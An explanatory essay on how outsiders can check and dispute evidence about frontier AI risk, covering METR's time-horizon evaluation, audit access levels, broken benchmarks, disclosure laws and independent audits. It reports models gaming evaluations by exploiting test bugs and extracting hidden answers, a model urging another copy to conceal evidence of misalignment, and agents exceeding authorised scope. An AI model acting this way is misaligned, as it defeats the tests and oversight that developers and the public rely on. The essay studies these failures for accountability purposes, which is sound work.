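# How the public can check and dispute evidence about AI risk

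## Why the public has to take evidence about AI second-hand

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also produce most of the evidence about what these models can do and how dangerous they are: test results, incident records, internal documents and forecasts. Third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or examine its developer's safety practices, supply some of the rest. Legislators, journalists, insurers and ordinary users see only what the developers and evaluators are willing and allowed to publish. How outsiders could check and challenge the evidence depends on what keeps them from seeing it.

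### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model repeatedly on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

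Sol's cheating left METR with three estimates of the model's time horizon, none of which it called a robust measurement. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR usually scores such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* described as nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours,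 the top of which is more than five years of full-time work.

A reader with statistical training could check a fair amount of the method. METR links to the analysis code and raw data in its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns there that values above 16 hours are unreliable. When it announced the current set of tasks in January, METR (2026) reported that 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had actual human times for only five of those 31. An estimate of 11.3 hours therefore rests on little data, however one scores the cheating. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In his version, difficulty hardly changes between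 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

The public also had to take other parts of the Sol result on trust. The difference between 11 hours and 270 depends on which runs count as cheating, and METR's own reviewers decide that after software and staff flag suspicious runs. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so nobody else can rerun the whole set. METR drew on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI for its broader conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI also supplied accounts of internal incidents and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

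METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said there was an informal understanding that this review covered only confidentiality, and that it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight or accountability", though it still thought the arrangement was an excellent step forward. METR's openness about the terms counts in its favour, but readers also have only its word for the informal understanding.

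### Five kinds of claim

Two weeks later, OpenAI gave its own account in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a report that a developer writes and publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. This one contains quite different kinds of claims. It covers disallowed content, hallucination, alignment, biological and cyber capabilities, and protective measures, and it includes results from outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that there can be little detail about how the results were produced.

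Some claims concern what a model can do. One success is enough to show an ability, but a claim that a model lacks an ability holds only for the tests that were tried. OpenAI reports that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, but a tester with more time or better tools might have got further. People can also read too much into positive results. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that a model with a 50% horizon of so many hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length, cannot necessarily be trusted with such tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, found broad claims based on narrow tests across the industry.

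How often a model behaves in a certain way depends on the setting. To estimate such rates, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write the final reply, and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. It found Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, finding out whether such models were safer or just hid problems better would take deep access to internal systems.

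A claim that safeguards hold covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI devoted more than 700,000 GPU hours to an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get around a model's protections. Even a search that large cannot prove that none exists. To check a claim about an incident, somebody has to establish what the system did, who noticed and when, but the logs and the witnesses are usually inside the company. For example, METR knew from OpenAI's disclosure that Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

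The last kind of evidence is forecasts, which nobody can verify on the day they appear. METR's current data give a doubling time for the time horizon of 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024, so the projection depends heavily on the starting year. Forecasts can be scored later only if the method stays the same. OpenAI had published forecasts for its previous model, GPT-5.5, but it then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with what users encountered.

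### What each level of access can show

How far anyone can test such claims depends on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the full system, including the weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), and allows fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results and help from the developer's staff.

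Access to a model's weights matters most for claims that the model does not behave in a certain way. Queries can expose a failure, but no finite number of them can guarantee that there is none. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure, which is far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its user's politics. An auditor trying to rule this out with queries can only collect cases in which the model does not pander. If a classifier trained on the model's internal representations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor would have better grounds for ruling it out.

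Someone who has only the model's weights needs documents to examine how the developer chose its data or ran its own tests. Casper and colleagues list techniques rather than kinds of claim, but matching each technique to a kind of claim gives roughly the following.

| Access | What the model can do | What it tends to do | Whether safeguards hold | What happened in an incident | What will happen later |
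|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Abilities that appear in tests | Behaviour on the prompts tried | Breaches, never their absence | Little | Past trend in scores |
| Partial internals | The same, better probed | Some internal signs | Stronger attacks | Little | Past trend in scores |
| Full weights | Dormant abilities as well | Internal evidence alongside behaviour | Strongest attacks | Reruns, without the record | Past trend in scores |
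| Documents, data and staff | Whether the tests were sound | Rates in real use | Which protections were running | Logs and witnesses | Plans and unreleased results |

METR's access to Sol belongs mostly in the top row. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual restraints) and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also chose to give it a few items from the bottom row. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that they yield concrete evidence about the actual system and carry less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is narrower than it looks.

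### Depending on other people's evidence

Members of the public can query a released model with its safeguards switched on, but for nearly everything else they rely on somebody who has seen more. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described this situation as person B having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim. He argued that B's reasons are genuine but odd, because they show that A has done the necessary inquiry without adding to the case for the claim itself. The chain of reliance can be long, but it has to end with a person who holds the evidence. Someone who read about Sol in the press relied on a journalist, who relied on METR, which relied on OpenAI, the company selling the model, for the benchmark scores.

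Hardwig thought it was reasonable even for experts to depend on what others know. He described a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Physicists and technicians had spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps 50 more on collecting data, and many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper was produced. A person who refused to believe anything they had not checked themselves would have cruder beliefs, and fewer of them would be justified. Hardwig concluded that lay people may raise objections, but only experts can judge whether the objections are any good.

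He allowed one important exception, which is that a lay person can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, because peers can test a biased colleague's arguments and will expose him. This assumes that the peers have the means to test them. One of the physicists expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years, but when one company holds the only records of how a model behaved internally, no other group can check its findings against those records.

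### Four gaps

Most obviously, the public lacks access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether its results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The public does not automatically learn more when an evaluator is given more access. METR carried out a deep investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but said that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk had been redacted (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

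Most readers also lack the expertise to check evidence, even when it is published. In March METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in regularisation, a statistical technique that restrains a model from fitting noise. The fix cut its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. Few readers could have spotted the error even with all the data. Specialists are struggling too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

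Even people with access and skill have little time to test a model. A METR horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. According to NPR, outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had an agreement for five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, but it received four and cut the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, 20 or more business days are often necessary.

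Conflicts of interest affect outside evaluators as well as developers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it benefits from free use of their products, that its need for access to unreleased models encourages cordial relations, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. Choosing only evaluators with no ties would shrink an already small field, so reducing conflicts of interest can also reduce the expertise available.

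### Checking a claim and deciding what to do about it

Better verification would not settle how much risk is acceptable. METR judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. Whether Sol can automate AI research is a factual question that access and skill help to answer. Someone also has to decide where the threshold should be, who should bear the remaining risk and what should happen when a model crosses the threshold, and a software engineer has no special authority over those choices. Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts covers only propositions for which there is evidence, so it does not extend to them. System cards tend to mix such choices with factual findings. When OpenAI writes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, tests can help show how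 much the safeguards reduce them, but "sufficiently" is a judgement about how much risk other people should accept.

Proposals to help outsiders assess the evidence fall into five broad groups. Advocates of open publication want developers to release enough data, code and method for any competent reader to check the work, an ideal close to what the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer called virtual witnessing. Supporters of independent audit, including Brundage and colleagues, want qualified outsiders to examine confidential material and publish an opinion on it. A third group prefers panels of experts who weigh the evidence as a whole and commit to forecasts that anyone can score later. A fourth wants opposed experts to cross-examine each other openly on the contested facts. Proponents of citizen deliberation think choices about what to do belong in the public sphere rather than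 with specialists, so they want people chosen by lot to hear the evidence and give advice.

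## The case for letting anyone check

Supporters of open publication hold that a claim deserves belief when any competent stranger could test it. Few ever will, but it matters that anyone who doubts the claim, or would profit from disproving it, can try without permission. A developer that publishes its tests cannot choose who examines them, whether rival companies, hostile academics or hobbyists. If the claim holds up after a year of such scrutiny, even a reader who cannot follow the statistics has a reason to believe it that does not depend on the developer's honesty.

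Hardwig thought experts could safely rely on each other because peers would expose a biased colleague. Peers can only do this if they can see the evidence, and publishing it lets them. Publication also means that nobody has to decide in advance who is qualified to look. Anyone who appoints an evaluator has to guess who will spot a mistake, but if the evidence is public, someone who was never appointed can find it.

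### Boyle's air-pump

Shapin and Schaffer traced this ideal to England around 1660 in their book *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985). Robert Boyle used a pump to draw air out of a glass globe and watched what happened to the things inside. In one experiment he enclosed a tube of mercury standing in a dish. As the pump removed the air, the mercury in the tube fell, though not all the way, which Boyle attributed to leaks. He called it a matter of fact that the mercury fell when the air was removed, but he declined to say whether the emptied globe held a true vacuum.

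In the chapter *Seeing and Believing*, Shapin and Schaffer argue that something one man had seen alone could not count as a matter of fact. The experience had to extend to many people, and in principle to everyone. They describe three ways Boyle achieved this: the pump, a way of writing reports, and a set of rules for how experimenters should treat one another.

The reports mattered because hardly anyone could see the pump at work. Boyle described his trials in enough detail for readers to picture them. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, called this technique virtual witnessing and saw it as a way to increase the number of witnesses. Boyle also reported his failures. He expected two smooth discs that stuck together in ordinary air to separate in the emptied globe, and he reported that they did not. This admission gave readers more reason to believe what he said about the mercury.

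The rules allowed people to argue about explanations without attacking each other or the experimental method. Franciscus Linus, a Jesuit, believed an invisible thread held the mercury up. Boyle thought Linus was wrong but praised how he argued, because Linus accepted that experiments should settle the matter.

Thomas Hobbes objected that the Royal Society, where Boyle's circle met, was not a public place, since it had a master who decided who could come in and witness the experiments. The witnesses had not all watched the same trial at the same time either, so he asked how their word differed from any other testimony. He also said that the pump leaked. Hobbes's point about testimony is hard to answer, because however vividly Boyle wrote, his readers had to take his word for what had happened until somebody else built a pump.

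That proved difficult. Shapin and Schaffer, studying the 1660s, found only a handful of working pumps and nobody who had built one from Boyle's text alone, without seeing a pump or talking to people who had seen one. Christiaan Huygens, who built his own in the Netherlands, found that water carefully purged of air stayed up in its tube when it should have fallen. The English suspected his pump, but accepted the result after he came to London in 1663 and helped produce it there. Until then, neither side could easily tell whether the machine or the theory was at fault.

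### Reports, code, weights and leaderboards

AI developers and testers publish rough counterparts to Boyle's report, pump and demonstrations. A system card is like his written report. Published test code is like the pump's design, since it lets outsiders run the same test on any model they can query. Releasing open weights is like giving people the pump itself, since anyone can download the model and try the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues described. A public leaderboard is closer to a demonstration before an audience, with the results of many models side by side.

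Most notable AI models now come from industry, and companies most often release them through an interface that accepts queries and returns answers, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index. Only a few developers publish their training code, so outsiders can seldom reproduce a result from scratch. Open weights alone are not enough for this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

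Outsiders are least able to examine the most capable models. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, so a researcher who wants to look inside a model as capable as today's leader may not have to wait long. But the open model will come from another company, with different training data and safeguards, so findings about how it behaves may not apply to the closed one.

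### From a score to a claim

A reader who reruns a test and gets the same score has checked only part of what the developer usually wants people to believe. The rest is a question of validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues define as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a test score. By this definition, the same score can support one claim but not another, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself.

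They propose working through the chain in three steps. The reader first asks whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. Next the reader states exactly what the claim is. Only then does the reader ask whether the evidence supports it, and this last step divides into five questions:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases? (content validity)
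- Do its results agree with an established standard? (criterion validity)
- Does it measure the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests? (construct validity)
- Do the results hold in other settings? (external validity)
- What happens when people act on the scores? (consequential validity)

Salaudeen and colleagues apply these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. The score offers little support for the claim that the model reasons like a graduate student. Anyone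 defending that claim would have to show that high scorers also do well on other kinds of reasoning, including reasoning outside science.

A more recent case shows how much a result can depend on a part of the test that most readers never see. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. In September 2026 it ran GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, with two harnesses, which are the software around a model that passes it information and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort.

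| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

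OpenAI had been pressing for something like the second harness since July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, explained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argued that these settings match how people use the model. The foundation used a plain harness to expose a model's weaknesses and treat all companies alike.

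Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with its own maker's tools. It now publishes both results with labels, but a score from one harness can't be fairly compared with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

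Outsiders could correct the error quickly because the foundation had published both results. When the model came out, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out the two harnesses on his weblog and gave the cost of each run. OpenAI announced in its launch post that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize agreed that the result was a milestone but said it was "not claiming" that Astra was artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. As the foundation acknowledged, the games have fixed rules and closed goals, so no score on them could show that a system has that ability.

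### What outsiders found when they looked

Some benchmarks turn out to have faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of a model's ability to fix software. Each problem gives the model a bug report from a public code project, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped make the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 earlier problems and keeping 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the questions were limiting progress.

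OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a function named "get_annotation". Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

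That percentage applies to the hardest problems, but people can easily misquote it as a figure for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%, so the leading models were already close to the practical limit.

OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, with up to 15 turns for each problem. All three could reproduce the official repair or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks, which means the material was in their training data. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identifying code. Nobody looking at the final percentage could have separated the effect of memorised answers from that of the faulty tests, which lowered scores.

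OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor built by the data company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, announced that the center would track the new benchmark on its public dashboard to help ground discussions of safety. In July OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation.

The second audit covered the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each one. The first review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Yet the best models were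 passing 80.3% of the tasks, so about a tenth of the benchmark must have been both broken and passed. Some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete repair, and in other cases a model may have seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it caught models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

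OpenAI had an interest in these findings, since a company whose models fail a test benefits if the test is flawed. But it also reported contamination in its own models, which was against its interest. Readers do not have to rely much on judging its motives, because the tasks are public. A sceptical engineer can open the examples and check whether the tests require something the problem left out.

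Leaderboards can mislead even when every question is sound. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the data was public, and they gathered some of it by crawling the site.

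Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This inflates a score even if nobody cheats, because votes are noisy. Ten equally good versions will get slightly different scores, and the highest will be too high. The same companies also received more of the Arena data. Google and OpenAI got an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's organisers had also quietly retired 205 of its 243 models, though their official list named only 47.

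Several members of the team worked at Cohere, a company whose models competed on the leaderboard, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclosed this. A defender of open publication would see the rivalry as an advantage, because a competitor with a grievance has the patience to go through two million votes and others can check its calculations.

### What companies disclose and what the law requires

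Outsiders had much of the raw material in these cases, but they have much less for most claims about frontier models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, gives each company up to 100 points for disclosing how it built and tested a model and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Two researchers judged each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and these five scored in the middle.

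The drop overstates how much companies have retreated, because the team also made many items stricter, introduced 55 new ones and left only nine unchanged. But companies did cooperate less. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still presented this edition as current in October 2026, notes that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is.

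Most companies publish some results on capabilities and risks, but they earned only 32% of the available points for disclosure about risk. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, the problem that spoiled SWE-bench. No company published enough for outsiders to reproduce its tests of a model's safeguards. Companies that release their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

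Wan and colleagues doubt that market pressure will change this, and legislators have started to require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Developers must report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days,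 or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Act itself requires a public summary of the content used for training.

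None of the three requires a developer to publish test questions, code or transcripts of a model's answers. They make companies write more reports like Boyle's, with penalties for dishonesty in some cases, but a company can comply without giving anyone what they need to repeat a test. Laws that require an outside audit take a different approach.

### Whether disclosure is only display

A critic can fairly call a published number advertising if nobody can test it. OpenAI's launch post for Astra contains an example. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. The announcement does not make clear whether Astra also ran without them, and readers cannot find out without the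 test set-up. The result is impressive if it did, but if Astra had those safeguards, the comparison proves little about the model.

Companies can also revise figures that nobody else can recompute. According to The Next Web, Fortune journalist Emily Forlini compared saved copies of the Astra post and found that five results had changed after publication. One hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked in the system card for the method behind OpenAI's internal hallucination test and could not find even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the data company Snorkel AI, gave a more innocent explanation, that settings and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. He said companies should adopt a norm of stating what changed.

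Still, public disclosure has some value. Forlini could catch the changes only because OpenAI had published specific numbers. Critics can later hold a company to its written commitments, and under SB 53 a false statement about catastrophic risk can cost the company money. Employees can also compare the published account with what they saw. These checks can expose a lie or a contradiction, but they do little to catch an honest mistake in a test that only the company can run.

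The evidence so far supports the critic on that point. Outsiders found errors in SWE-bench, Chatbot Arena and the reporting of ARC-AGI-3 because they had access to the questions, the votes or the results under each harness. With OpenAI's hallucination test, they could only complain that the details were missing. Supporters of open publication should therefore ask for a test's materials and treat a system card without them as a statement by an interested party.

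Even if everything were published, many people couldn't afford to check it, much as many couldn't afford an air-pump. A single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost tens of thousands of dollars, and one of the richest companies in the field did the most thorough audit of SWE-bench Pro. Publishing a test can also ruin it. Because SWE-bench was public, engineers could find its faults, but models could also learn its answers. ARC Prize and METR keep some tasks private for this reason. In tests of biological or cyber capabilities, the questions themselves may be dangerous. Someone has to examine that material on the public's behalf, and the public then has to decide how far to trust that person's report.

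## The case for independent auditors

When developers cannot publish the evidence, or most readers could not interpret it, supporters of independent audits want the public to rely on a qualified outsider's opinion. Investors, few of whom ever see a company's ledgers, similarly rely on a signed statement from an accountant who has seen them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies also show confidential material to prospective buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who try to break into a computer system at its owner's request.

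Confidential evidence will probably matter more as AI improves. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house or offer them only to selected customers, so nobody can learn about them by testing the public product. Companies already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, because they could help an attacker. As developers combine several models into one system, it will also be harder to tell from the final answer how the system reached it.

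People who have worked together on a model may stop voicing doubts about it, and a safety team can come under pressure to approve it before a launch date. An outside auditor is less exposed to these problems, and one who has seen several companies can compare them and pass on good practice. Audits also help customers. Without a credible check, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less, and a hospital choosing between them would have to investigate both or guess.

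Miles Brundage and many co-authors made an early version of this case in 2020, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They thought companies' ethical principles were too vague to check, and asked how developers could make "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough for evidence to count for or against them. Among other measures, they proposed outside auditing and recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund it. Six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* filled in much of the detail. Several people who wrote it work for organisations that test AI models, so they have experience of the work but also stand to benefit if there is more of it.

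### Coins and boilers

England has had a form of independent audit since the thirteenth century. In the Trial of the Pyx, a jury of goldsmiths tests coins that the Royal Mint has set aside in a box, or pyx. A shopkeeper could not melt down every coin to check its gold content, but could rely on a sample tested by skilled people who had no part in making the coins.

The trial also shows that a test's result depends on the standard used. In 1710, when Isaac Newton was Master of the Mint, the jury found that his gold coins were less pure than the reference plate. Newton replied that the plate was purer than the law required.

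Germany's boiler inspectors show how private inspection can gain public authority. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local boiler owners formed an association to inspect one another's equipment regularly. Owners in other regions did the same, and German states came to accept the associations' inspections in place of visits by their own officials. The associations grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, lifts and much else.

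The coins and boilers in these precedents were easier to audit than AI models are. Coins from one batch are nearly identical, so testing a few is enough to judge the rest, and engineers could examine burst boilers to learn why they failed. Two versions of an AI model may behave quite differently, and for the worst risks there may be no past disaster to learn from. AI auditors therefore have to state exactly what they examined and what they assumed about everything they didn't.

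### From a claim to an opinion

Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. The document centres on claim-based assessments with public reports. In these assessments, an evaluator starts from a statement that could be false and asks what evidence would support it.

In November Apollo agreed to try the approach at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. "Subversion" here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions.

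- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring subversion out.
- The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Once the claims are settled, the auditor needs **criteria**. Somebody has to decide what counts as an attempt at subversion and how hard a test must push to be "strong". Unless this is decided before the results are in, the company can call an awkward incident minor. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a developer against its own published policies, the law and industry best practice, as well as measures the auditors choose themselves. But best practice is still underdeveloped. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, acknowledged in its *FMF Technical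 Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that a lack of technical standards led to inconsistent designs.

The auditor then asks for evidence that fits each claim. To check whether models attempted subversion in internal use, the auditor needs usage records and whatever the company's monitors flagged. Checking a claim about training incentives requires material from the training itself. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) lists what an outsider should see, including versions of the model saved partway through training, the tasks it practised on, the signals that rewarded it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that an outsider can review this material and report only the conclusion, so the developer doesn't have to publish its methods.

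A company could still give auditors only the evidence that makes it look good. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw random samples from the company's logs, compare private documents with public ones, and give employees a protected way to report omissions. They say that if a company refuses a request without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

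When testing a model, auditors can run new experiments, repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to see whether it conducted them as described, and interview staff to find out whether people follow the written rules. They can also use statistical methods to check that the model they tested is the one the public is using. When a model acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, auditors have to examine the record of everything it did, because it may have reached the right result by a forbidden shortcut. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, describes how evaluators struggle with the volume of these records. The investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face used other AI agents to search the records, and acknowledged that this introduced its own biases.

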